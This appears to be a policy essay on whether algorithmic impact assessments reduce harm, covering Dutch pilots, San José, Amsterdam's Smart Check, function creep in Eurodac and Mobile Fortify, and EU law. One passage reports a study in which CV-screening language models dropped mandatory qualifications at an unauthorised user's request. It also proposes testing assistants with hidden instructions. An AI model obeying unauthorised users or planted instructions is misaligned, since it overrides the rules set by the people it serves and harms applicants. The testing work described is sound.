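A regulator can order an organisation to review its system, but the review protects people only if it leads to changes. Suppose an official reviewing the city's benefits assistant notices that it often misreads handwritten rent statements. She adds the problem to the impact assessment, the software company fixes the extraction step, and fewer families get their money late.

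The city now has a changed document, a changed system and less harm, but each of these changes can happen without the next. The company might ignore the note, or it might fix the software only for the city to find that a shortage of caseworkers caused most late payments. Most of the published evidence concerns documents and what participants thought of the process. In a few cases, outsiders can trace a review to a changed system, but researchers have rarely measured the harm afterwards.

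### Research on privacy impact assessments

Organisations have used privacy impact assessments, which include the DPIA, since the 1990s. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) reviewed what is known about how these assessments work in practice. They searched four scientific databases in November 2023, found 746 records and included 45 studies based on real experience.

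Thirty of the 45 were primary research. Of these, 28 used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and only four used quantitative methods (two used both). In many of the 45, people described their own assessments, including ones at Siemens and Vodafone.

The reviewers checked the 28 qualitative studies against a standard list of questions. Nearly all had a clear aim and a suitable method, but only ten adequately described how they collected their data, and only five adequately described how they analysed it. Readers often can't tell how many people a researcher interviewed, or whether a second researcher would have reached the same conclusions.

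All four quantitative studies were surveys, and in three of them the respondents did not represent any wider group. The fourth went to the data protection authorities of the 27 EU countries and got a good response, with 17 replies. But it mostly collected opinions, and a regulator's opinion of privacy assessments can't show whether organisations misused less data.

The studies also contradict each other. Some practitioners reported that assessments catch problems early, when they are cheap to fix, and that the benefits far outweigh the costs. Others saw little evidence that assessments achieve their goals. Both groups may be right about their own experience, because an assessment at the design stage is very different from one done after launch. Iwaya and colleagues call for stronger research designs, such as controlled studies and cohort studies, which follow groups over time.

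One practitioner's account in the review shows how an assessment can change for the worse. The clients disliked many of the recommendations, and there was tension over wording the final report to make it less useful to critics. The reviewers point out that a misleading assessment can itself create a risk, because managers rely on it to decide whether to go ahead and which safeguards to choose.

### Fifteen Dutch pilots and a plan for the NHS

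In 2023, Utrecht University and a Dutch government technology team guided public bodies through 15 trials of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch name). In each trial, three to twenty people, such as lawyers, data scientists and managers, discussed one algorithm and answered the assessment's questions together. The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days.

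*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants liked the FRAIA. Those who had doubted its value were pleasantly surprised, and participants said they better understood why they should discuss rights. One said it had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on".

It is unclear whether anyone took that action. Straatman and colleagues do not name any algorithm that an organisation changed or stopped. Their questionnaire asked what participants would do with the results but not whether the algorithm had changed, and some groups answered it straight after the last session. Utrecht's staff normally had no access to the completed forms. The pilots produced documents, and participants said they had learned something.

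Larger changes were unlikely, because almost all the organisations had chosen an algorithm they had already built or put into use. Some had not considered who would receive the completed form or whether it would inform a decision. In a few pilots, the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough for the group to take the case back to the people responsible. Those people decided what to do, since the guides had no authority over the algorithms.

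All the participants were volunteers, and the organisers struggled to find enough of them. Straatman and colleagues note that this made the reviews less likely to include a very risky or controversial algorithm. A compulsory assessment might achieve more because it would include riskier systems, but it might achieve less because some participants would resent it.

A British proposal would have given reviewers more leverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) describes an impact assessment for AI in healthcare that the institute designed with the NHS AI Lab. Companies would have to complete it to get data held by a public body. Since a company can't build its product without the data, whoever controls access can insist on changes before work begins.

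The lab's commitment to a trial changed the planned conditions for access to data, but it does not show that any medical AI became safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself found little agreement on how to judge whether an assessment is effective, and recommended extensive trials before governments write such assessments into law.

### San José's cameras

In San José, California, outsiders can see that a system's purpose changed, in large part because of a newspaper. In July 2023, the city council told staff to evaluate whether object detection software could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. Staff mounted cameras on a city vehicle and drove it around one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

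The city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society, a research institute, on an assessment that let community groups comment on the pilot. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people rather than help them find housing. They asked whether the software was for enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. After the software detected a van, the city could send either a tow truck or a social worker.

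Before the assessment was finished, The Guardian ran a front-page story about the pilot, and the public reacted angrily. The city then dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and refocused the project on road safety.

In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) discuss their own institute's assessment but give the article more credit for getting the city to act. This is persuasive because they had a reason to claim the credit themselves. The article seems to have made the city abandon the old purpose, and the assessment helped it choose a new one, since residents had named road safety as a priority during the assessment.

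The city might have made the same change later without the article, because it had meant to consider residents' views before using the technology more widely. Nobody can count the vans that the city would otherwise have towed, either. A camera that photographs a pothole also photographs any tent beside it, so homeless people are safer only as long as the city keeps to the new purpose.

Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, hold assessments in public and build links with journalists. City staff told them that earlier publication could have answered some of the article's concerns. But assessors usually need the developer's cooperation to examine an unfinished system, and a developer may refuse access to a team that briefs the press. Young and Kneese acknowledge this conflict.

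### Amsterdam's reviews and its pilot

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate, went through far more review than San José's cameras. Its entry in the Algorithm Register lists a DPIA, an IAMA, an AI impact assessment, an information security scan and an ethical guide. The city was so confident in the result that it immediately gave Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, all the code and documents it requested. Other agencies had stalled similar requests for months or years.

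The reviews and early tests led the city to change the model, but not to abandon it. The city later scrapped it because biases remained in the live pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The register lists September 2023 as the end date, about two months after the pilot, but does not include a reason.

The written reviews had therefore failed to predict how the model would behave. The pilot revealed the problem, but only because the city measured bias, which not every agency does. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

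Amsterdam's reviews may have encouraged its staff to test the model. But officials who cared enough to order five reviews might well have had it tested anyway, so the comparison with Rotterdam and France can't show that the reviews caused the difference.

Some people had objected before the pilot. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, report that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, was shocked to hear in February 2023 that an algorithm would assess every application. He had informally advised the city for nearly two years. Neither he nor the Participation Council could stop the project.

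### Whether a cancelled project is a success

Cancelling a harmful system helps people only if whatever replaces it is better. Before Smart Check, caseworkers decided which applications needed investigation, and they can be biased too. Suppose that 1,000 honest people apply, half of them women:

| Who chooses the applications | Men needlessly investigated | Women needlessly investigated | Total |
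|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model | 15 | 25 | 40 |

In this invented example, the model is biased against women, but women are better off with it than with the caseworkers. Cancelling it would restore equal treatment but increase needless investigations by half. A city could reasonably reject the model anyway, because an official system that treats women worse than men is unfair even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Amsterdam had an easier choice, since its pilot did not show Smart Check to be both fair and effective.

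Timing also matters. Amsterdam spared later applicants from a biased model, but only after working on it for years and using it to process live applications. Ending the project in March 2022, as the Participation Council wanted, would have avoided the pilot. But the city would have had no evidence from real applicants, and another official might have revived the idea.

The number of cancellations is therefore a poor measure of how well reviews work. A reviewer who blocked every project would score perfectly, even if some of the projects would have helped people. A European study of health impact assessments found that none of the 17 it examined had led to a cancellation, and interpreted this as a sign that assessments are meant to inform policy, not hinder it. But people might also be ignoring a process that never stops anything. It would be more useful for organisations to record why they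 cancelled a system, what replaced it and how people fared afterwards.

### What older impact assessments achieved

Governments assessed the effects of their plans on health, equality, business and the environment long before they used AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a 2021 literature review, collects studies of whether this changed anything. The results vary widely:

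| Assessments studied | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Australia and New Zealand | 47 | 65% led directly to a change in the policy |
| Health, international | 135 | Little evidence that plans took up the findings |
| Health, effects of policies | 54 | Only half reached the decision-makers |
| Regulation, EU and UK | 31 | 13 improved understanding of the problem, and officials used 16 in a perfunctory way |
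| Environmental justice, United States | 50 | 33 led to a remedy, such as a clean-up, compensation or a halt to construction |

The first two studies in the table may disagree because they covered different countries or because the researchers counted different things as an effect. Even when a policy changes after an assessment, the assessment may not have caused the change. The European health study used the term "opportunistic effectiveness" for cases where a decision matched an assessment's findings but the government would have made it anyway.

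In the first five years of a Dutch environmental test, officials added environmental information to the notes explaining draft laws, but the information played only a limited role in policy-making and did little to improve the laws.

Learning is the benefit these studies report most often. Interviewees in England, the Netherlands and Northern Ireland said that health assessments had made decision-makers more aware of health, much as the Dutch algorithm pilots made participants more aware of rights. This awareness could improve later projects even if the assessed project doesn't change. But staff take what they learned with them when they leave, and much of the evidence comes from participants' self-reports.

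This record is only a rough guide to AI. A team can remove a data field from a program much more easily than ministers can renegotiate a law, so an early review of an AI system might lead to more changes. The effects may also be easier to measure, because software can log every decision, while a policy's effect on obesity might take decades to appear. But a supplier can update an AI model a month after the assessment, after which the reviewers' conclusions may no longer apply.

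The American environmental cases are the least applicable to AI systems. They mostly concerned physical projects, and US law lets public agencies demand changes from private developers. When a city completes a FRIA, no outside body has a similar duty to approve the project. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that assessments rarely change much when they come after officials have chosen a project.

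Even the better results in the table concern only decisions and remedies. They do not show how many people became healthier or safer. The Scottish Government review found too little information to say whether assessments are worth their cost.

### When the form measures the wrong thing

An organisation can improve every figure on its review form without making people better off. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that the "impacts" an organisation measures are stand-ins for harm. For example, an environmental assessment estimates how much a factory will pollute a river, but it doesn't measure the harm, which is the illness of someone who drinks the water.

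The benefits assistant has the same problem. Suppose the city's form records how many applicants the assistant wrongly flags, and the number falls from 1,000 a year to 800. In the same year, the city cuts staff and the average check takes 15 days instead of five:

Before: 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 days of needless waiting

After: 800 × 15 = 12,000 days

The recorded impact has fallen by a fifth, while families wait more than twice as long in total. Neither figure shows which families could wait without being harmed.

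In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. As the political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out, the model predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether officials will place the child in foster care, not whether abuse will occur. Abuse that nobody reports is missing from its data, and a family that officials have treated unfairly can look dangerous. A review that checked only how accurately the model makes these predictions would miss both problems.

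Metcalf and colleagues also examine a consulting firm's 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook's role in the conflict in Myanmar. The assessment listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. It did not mention the main harm, a refugee crisis in which about 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh and to which Facebook was accused of contributing. Yet the assessment and public pressure together led Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including its commander-in-chief's, though too late for the refugees.

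An organisation can't easily discover such gaps by itself. If it knows only about the harms it finds with its form, the form will always look complete. Metcalf and colleagues call this "the assessor's regress". They propose bringing in other kinds of experts and the people affected, and submitting the result to an outside body that can order changes.

One reply is that reviewers have to measure something, and they can count wrongful flags now, while tracing evictions to a late payment could take years. Metcalf and colleagues accept that measures like the count of wrongful flags are necessary, but argue that reviewers should keep checking them against what happens to people. The city could do this by also recording late payments and asking applicants how delays affected them.

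Their claim that accountability needs a body with formal power is harder to assess, because publicity sometimes works without one. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and a colleague showed that commercial face analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared those systems with others the audit had not covered, and found the audited ones significantly less biased. Because it has a comparison group, this study is better evidence of a changed system than the Dutch, San José or Amsterdam cases. However, it concerns outside audits of products already on sale, not reviews before deployment.

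A review also cannot create public pressure unless someone publishes it. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published over a decade on working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk, and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it was never published, so the public could not press the government to respond.

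A court can compel disclosure of how a system is used. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that officials could legally use only to find people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examinations in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the legal challenge to the system succeeded.

### How to measure the effect on harm

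A government could learn much more by introducing a review duty in stages. Suppose it has 40 agencies that use AI to make decisions about people. It draws lots, and 20 agencies start reviewing their systems now while the other 20 start in two years. Researchers record the rate of harm in both groups before and after the first group starts:

effect of reviews = change in agencies with reviews − change in agencies still waiting

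Suppose wrongful refusals fall from 12 to 8 per 10,000 decisions in the first group and from 12 to 11 in the second:

(8 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −3

The reviews would then have prevented about three wrongful refusals per 10,000 decisions. The rest of the improvement probably had another cause, such as better software, because it also occurred where nobody did a review.

Drawing lots to decide which agencies go first prevents the most careful ones from all going first, as they would if the government asked for volunteers. To count errors fairly, independent caseworkers would decide a random sample of cases again, without knowing which group each case came from. For security, the researchers could count confirmed incidents and have the same testers attack systems in both groups.

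**Serious harm is rare, so a study would need many decisions to detect a reduction.** Suppose one decision in 10,000 causes serious harm and reviews prevent a quarter of it, about the same share as in the earlier illustrative chain. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 2.2 million decisions in each group, with about 220 serious harms in the group without reviews and 165 in the group with them. It would need more decisions if a few badly run agencies cause most of the harm. A national benefits agency might make enough decisions, but many smaller agencies would not.

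Researchers could instead count milder, more common events, such as needless checks. But they would then face Metcalf and colleagues' problem and have to show that agencies with fewer needless checks also cause serious harm less often.

**People don't report most harm.** A good review may also make it easier to complain. Suppose an agency wrongs 100 people a year and 10 of them complain. After a review, it wrongs only 80, but a clearer refusal letter leads 20% of them to complain instead of 10%. Complaints rise from 10 to 16 even though harm has fallen by a fifth. Anyone who looked only at complaints would conclude that the review had made things worse, so the study needs its own sample of cases.

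An agency might keep its most dangerous system out of the comparison by relabeling it as exempt or withdrawing it just before the review. Researchers should therefore list every system before drawing lots and keep following the people each system affected, even if the agency relabels or withdraws it. Also, if a review in one city leads a supplier to fix its product, cities still waiting for a review may receive the same fix. The reviews would then seem to have no effect because they had helped both groups.

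A government rarely has enough trained reviewers to start everywhere at once. If some agencies have to wait anyway, drawing lots is a fair way to choose them and doesn't delay the safeguard just for the sake of research. The most dangerous systems should be reviewed immediately and left out of the study, even though this means learning less about the cases that matter most.

Governments usually set one deadline for everyone, as the United States did in April 2026, which leaves no group with a later deadline for comparison. The EU's rules may allow a weaker comparison. From December 2027, public bodies that screen job applicants with high-risk AI must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), while most private employers need not. Public and private employers differ in many other ways, so researchers would have to compare how their error rates change over time, and start counting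 wrongful rejections well before the duty begins.

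## When a system is put to new uses after approval

Reviewers can assess only the uses described to them. If an organisation later finds another use for a system, the approval on file can make the new use look approved too. Function creep is the gradual extension of a system or its data to purposes that nobody reviewed at the start.

### What counts as function creep

*The Concept of Function Creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often apply the term to any expansion they dislike. The proper activity is the job the system is meant to do. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of job, not just the amount of work. It is imperceptible if the people responsible don't acknowledge how much they have changed the system's job, even if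 they act openly. Such a change is contestable because it needs a debate and hasn't had one.

For Koops, the missing acknowledgement is what separates function creep from innovation. Here is how the definition might apply to the city's benefits assistant:

| Change | Function creep? |
|---|---|
| The assistant reads 60,000 applications a year instead of 50,000 | No. It does more of the same job. |
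| The city council votes to extend it to housing benefit after a public debate and a new review | No. The job changes, but everyone acknowledges it. |
| Fraud investigators start receiving a copy of the weekly list "for information" | Yes. A tool for finding missing information now helps to choose suspects. |

An open change can still be unjust or illegal, and function creep can turn out to be harmless.

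Critics writing for the AI Now Institute object that definitions like this one treat function creep as an exception, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This ability is a good reason to plan for new uses in the first review. But if every reuse counted as function creep, the term would no longer distinguish the council's vote from the investigators' list.

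### Why systems acquire new uses

Once an organisation has paid for data and software, another use costs very little. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes a passage from the book *Infoglut* in which Mark Andrejevic calls function creep "all but irresistible" for this reason. The techniques that find fraud, or customers about to change phone company, also work for tracking terrorists.

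Suppose a separate fraud-screening system would cost the city €1 million, while giving investigators the assistant's list would cost €5,000. If either option would save the city €50,000, nobody would build the separate system, but sharing the list looks like an easy decision. Neither calculation includes the harm to families whom investigators wrongly suspect.

A large change in use can also go unnoticed when it happens in small steps. The city might let team leaders see the list to plan workloads, then let them compare how quickly each caseworker clears it, then use the comparison in appraisals. Each step resembles the one before, but the purpose statement excludes the last one. Reviewers should therefore compare every new use with the original statement, not with last year's practice.

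Emergencies make people accept uses they would otherwise have rejected. Often nobody is responsible for noticing that a system's use has changed. The original reviewers have moved on to other projects, the supplier can't see how its customer uses the system, and the staff who could report the new use find it helpful.

### Eurodac, from asylum to policing

The EU created Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to help decide which country had to handle an asylum application. The founding regulation of December 2000 limited its use to that purpose. From January 2003, governments took the fingerprints of every asylum applicant aged 14 or over and stored them for up to ten years. An official in Germany could then see whether an applicant had already applied in Greece.

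On 25 March 2004, two weeks after the Madrid train bombings, EU leaders asked the European Commission to look for ways to use the Union's databases, including Eurodac, against terrorism. The Commission proposed police access in 2009, left it out of a new proposal in 2010 and brought it back in 2012. Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2013.

Since 20 July 2015, police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have been able to compare fingerprints with Eurodac when they investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. They must first search other databases, including their own country's. They also need reasonable grounds to think the comparison will substantially help in a specific case, and a separate authority must check each request. The regulation forbids systematic searches.

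The lawmakers argued that police need the fullest and most up-to-date information to fight serious crime. Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, replied in 2012 that having already collected data is not a reason to use it for something else, and that the Commission had not justified singling out asylum seekers. His objection is strong because police can match crime-scene fingerprints only to people whose prints are in a database they can search. Eurodac makes asylum seekers' prints available for such searches. Most EU citizens have also given fingerprints, for passports or identity cards, but police generally can't search those for crime-scene matches.

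The safeguards limit this unfairness but don't remove it. Someone who applied for asylum in 2010 gave her fingerprints under rules that did not let the police search them, but five years later the police could search them.

A 2024 regulation, which applies from 12 June 2026, adds facial images and identity details, lowers the minimum age to six, and makes controlling irregular migration one of the database's purposes.

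Eurodac is a clear example of the gradual extension that critics usually mean by "function creep." It does not fit Koops's strict sense of the term, because lawmakers debated and published each of these changes. Public debate gave opponents a chance to win safeguards, but the people in the database had no vote.

### Mobile Fortify, from airports to streets

Mobile Fortify, the US Department of Homeland Security's face-scanning app, relies on a system built for travellers. Congress had required US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the department's border agency, to record arrivals and departures with biometrics such as faces or fingerprints. According to CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018), the resulting service compares a new photo of a traveller with photos from passports, visas, earlier border crossings and other encounters with the department.

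CBP later developed the app for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. The *Mobile Fortify* entry in DHS's AI inventory gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app became operational.

An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches the Traveler Verification Service. If it finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search IDENT, the department's main biometric database. It includes fingerprints and photos that border officers have taken from foreign visitors since 2004. A match can return a name, date of birth, possible citizenship and family relationships. CBP stores the new images in the Automated Targeting System, which also holds travellers' photos.

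Together, the government databases the app draws on contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, cites reports that the app can also use FBI and State Department records.

The best evidence about the new use is a privacy threshold analysis, the short check that decides whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* quotes it at length. The table compares the street scans with the border checks that CBP assessed in 2018:

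| | Border check | Street scan |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the camera | People entering or leaving the country | Anyone an officer encounters and decides to scan |
| Can a US citizen refuse? | Yes, an officer checks her documents instead | No |
| How long CBP keeps a citizen's photo | Up to 12 hours | 15 years |
| What happens if a match is in doubt | An officer checks identity documents | Officers have reportedly sometimes trusted the match over documents |

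CBP therefore keeps a citizen's photo roughly 11,000 times as long if an officer takes it on the street.

The technical task may be harder too. At an airport, the service usually compares a traveller with the few hundred people on the passenger list, but a pedestrian is on no such list. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10 million comparisons. For someone whose photo is not in the collection:

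200 photos: chance of a false match ≈ 0.002%

10 million photos: chance of a false match ≈ 63%

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that each comparison is independent. An operator can require a closer match, but the software then misses more true matches. Good results at a boarding gate are therefore weak evidence that the app works on a street.

### The privacy review and the department's case

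Homeland Security reviewed the app before using it. Sources differ on whether the threshold analysis dates from February or 12 May 2025. The privacy officers of both agencies found that the app required a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice about its records, but then decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient".

ICE relied on a May 2019 assessment of its enforcement database to cover the app. In a letter with two dozen other organisations, EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, objected that this assessment covers only people whom ICE is investigating or may deport. Under the app's own threshold analysis, officers may scan people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". EPIC is right that the older assessment does not fit, because an assessment of that database had no need to consider what happens to passers-by.

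Other safeguards had weakened. A 2023 department directive barred officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* quotes WIRED's finding that the department approved the app after dismantling central privacy reviews and quietly removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

In January 2026, eight months after Mobile Fortify went into use, ICE had not finished the app's AI impact assessment or identified its possible harms. That July, three months after the federal deadline for such safeguards, the Department of Homeland Security generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). FedScoop did not report whether the Mobile Fortify assessment was finished.

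The department justifies the app on the grounds that officers in the field have little information and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. The app identifies people faster and supports immigration enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims. The threshold analysis cites existing immigration laws as legal authority and links the app to President Trump's January 2025 order on immigration enforcement.

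This case is fairly strong for some of the data. CBP's 2018 assessment already listed immigration enforcement among the reasons for keeping entry and exit records, so a visitor who overstays his visa has little reason to be surprised if an immigration officer finds his visa photo. The case is much weaker for citizens, who gave their photos to get a passport, and for storing new images of people whose faces match no existing record.

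The app's misidentification rate is unknown. EPIC's letter mentions a US citizen whom ICE wrongly considered deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity", but the press reported that case in April 2025, before the app became operational. The case shows the danger of trusting a biometric match, but it is not evidence of an error by the app.

The app still spread quickly. By February 2026, officers had used it more than 100,000 times, according to an estimate in WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that face recognition was integral to that year's enforcement campaign in Minnesota, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

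The group of users is also growing. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Local police would then search photos the government collected for travel. It is unclear how officers would be trained or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

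Responsibility for the app is also divided between ICE and CBP. In the inventory, ICE says that it did not train, test or evaluate the models and refers readers to CBP, which owns them. To notice that the system now does a different job, someone has to combine CBP's knowledge of how the software performs with ICE's knowledge of whom its officers scan.

### The compatibility test

In the EU, an organisation that wants to reuse personal data usually has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The test closely follows the factors the Article 29 Working Party proposed in 2013: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the effects on people and any safeguards.

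The city would probably fail the test if it wanted to give its fraud investigators the assistant's list. Both purposes concern benefits, but applicants gave their details to get help, the data reveal their finances, and they could be investigated as a result.

The test rightly compares the new use with the purpose of collection, so a series of small steps can't make a distant purpose compatible. But the organisation applies the test itself, and it may never do so if it doesn't recognise the use as new.

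An organisation can also skip the test if the person consents, or if a law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as public security. A law like the one that opened Eurodac to the police can therefore replace the test with a political decision, which courts may still review.

The test also covers only personal data. If the city moved its assistant to a different benefit with different applicants, it might reuse no old data, yet the assistant could make many more mistakes.

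### Article 25 of the AI Act

Under Article 25, a company or public body takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that this includes general-purpose systems. A company or public body also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

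Suppose the city buys a program that only finds blank fields on forms, a use that is probably not high-risk, and then starts using it to recommend who is eligible for benefits. The city would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the program complies, as if it had developed the program itself.

This puts the duties on whoever chose the new use, which is fair, but that organisation may be unable to meet them. The city doesn't know how the supplier trained the model. Article 25 requires the original provider to help and hand over information, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The Commission's draft encourages general-purpose providers to exclude high-risk uses clearly. A provider that does so avoids both the duties for high-risk systems and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

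The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's materials, so it is unclear when a different use counts as a change of purpose. For example, an employee who pastes CVs into an office assistant changes neither the software nor its manual. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, which need to settle this question. The provider duties that Article 25 would transfer do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, and a harmful new use outside the high-risk list does not trigger them.

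### Review triggers, expiry dates and logs

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments to update their algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. The scheduled updates are more valuable because the others depend on staff recognising a change, and function creep is by definition a change they do not acknowledge. But if staff begin to use an office tool that never needed an AIA for decisions about the public, there is no assessment to update.

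Expiry dates go further, because the system stops unless someone renews its approval. But by the time approval expires, staff rely on the system, and managers may renew it without much thought. The city could require the head of the benefits office to justify each renewal against the original purpose statement and to list everyone who has used the system.

Deleting data on time is more reliable, because deleted data cannot be reused. If CBP deleted street photos within 12 hours, as it does with citizens' photos at airports, it could not repurpose them under a later policy. However, investigators would also lose evidence of wrongful scans.

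Logs can reveal a new use that nobody reported. Every month, the city could list each time someone other than a caseworker or auditor opened a recommendation, or anyone opened one after the case had closed. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations could expose unlawful face searches because examiners had a list of fugitives to compare the searches with.

This control fails when the purpose is broad. In a leaked email, ICE told its officers to use Mobile Fortify "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know". Almost any scan of a stranger fits that purpose. The app already records where officers take each photo, but even a perfect log would reveal few breaches of such a broad purpose.

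Public registers help outsiders only if agencies keep them current. FedScoop found that ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then reported in the July 2026 update that it had been deployed in June 2025. For about a year, people outside the agency would have had no reason to ask how officers were using it.

### When the purpose stays the same

An approval can also go out of date even when the purpose stays the same. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models that screen job applications. They wrote 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs, adding or removing known qualifications, and had each model assess every CV 20 times. They also varied how they asked for a judgement and who could override the rules.

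When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. But when they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that switched from scores to yes-or-no answers could stop detecting missing qualifications, even though the system's purpose would still be to screen CVs.

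Changing the model can have a similar effect. The researchers found that the score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that switched from the first model to one of the other two but kept the cut-off at 53 could let through candidates whom the new model itself would reject.

Permissions and prompts affect security too. The models complied 65% of the time when a user without authority asked them to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate, and their instructions did not restrict such changes. When a rule limited what users could change, the models complied about 6% of the time. A developer who deleted that rule while tidying a long prompt would restore the weakness, and people reading the purpose statement would not know about it.

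The study compared different set-ups using artificial CVs and open-weight models, rather than following a working system over time. The comparison is still good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that changing the model, prompts, interface, screening rules or permissions can undermine an earlier decision to deploy.

The city's purpose statement requires a new review if anything in the statement changes, but it leaves a gap by not requiring one if the supplier installs a new model or rewrites the prompt. A full review of every small edit would be unworkable, and staff would soon stop reporting edits. The city could instead test the assistant after each change on a fixed set of old applications with known errors, some containing hidden instructions. If the assistant misses more errors, obeys a hidden instruction or wrongly flags one group more often, the approval should lapse until reviewers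 have looked again.

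## General-purpose models and agents

The city can retest its assistant after every change because it knows what the assistant is for. But the company that trained the assistant's language model has no complete list of uses to test. The same model may write wedding speeches, correct code and rank job applicants, and customers will think of uses the company did not expect.

The most serious objection to purpose specification is that it is hard to apply to general-purpose models. If the developer writes only that its model "processes language", reviewers have nothing specific to assess, but a list of 50 uses will soon be incomplete because customers will find others.

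### A law built around purposes

In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) criticize the first design of the EU AI Act. They argue that its drafters thought of AI as statistical software and of harm as coming mostly from data. COMPAS, a program used by American judges and probation officers, fits this picture. An officer entered five facts, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier arrests, and received a score for the risk of reoffending. A reviewer could ask who used the score, on whom, and how often it was wrong.

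GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, had no intended purpose. Ten months later, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that relied heavily on intended purposes. The Commission had set out this approach in February 2020, before GPT-3 existed, and Boine and Rolnick think lawmakers kept it because they had already started with it. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose systems to a text designed around end uses, which Boine and Rolnick consider a poor fit.

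Their criticism applies more strongly to models than to the products companies build with them. A company that used GPT-3 to sort CVs would have given its product a purpose, so the first draft could have covered that product. But the draft dealt poorly with harm that begins in the model itself. If a model has learned to associate foreign names with dishonesty, every product that contains it may repeat the mistake, and no single customer will see the whole pattern.

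### Duties based on what a model can do

Lawmakers eventually gave general-purpose models their own duties. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe this as one of the most controversial parts of the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final text defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however the provider sells it. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and come in two levels:

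| Type of model | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Document how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, respect copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data |
| A model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers |

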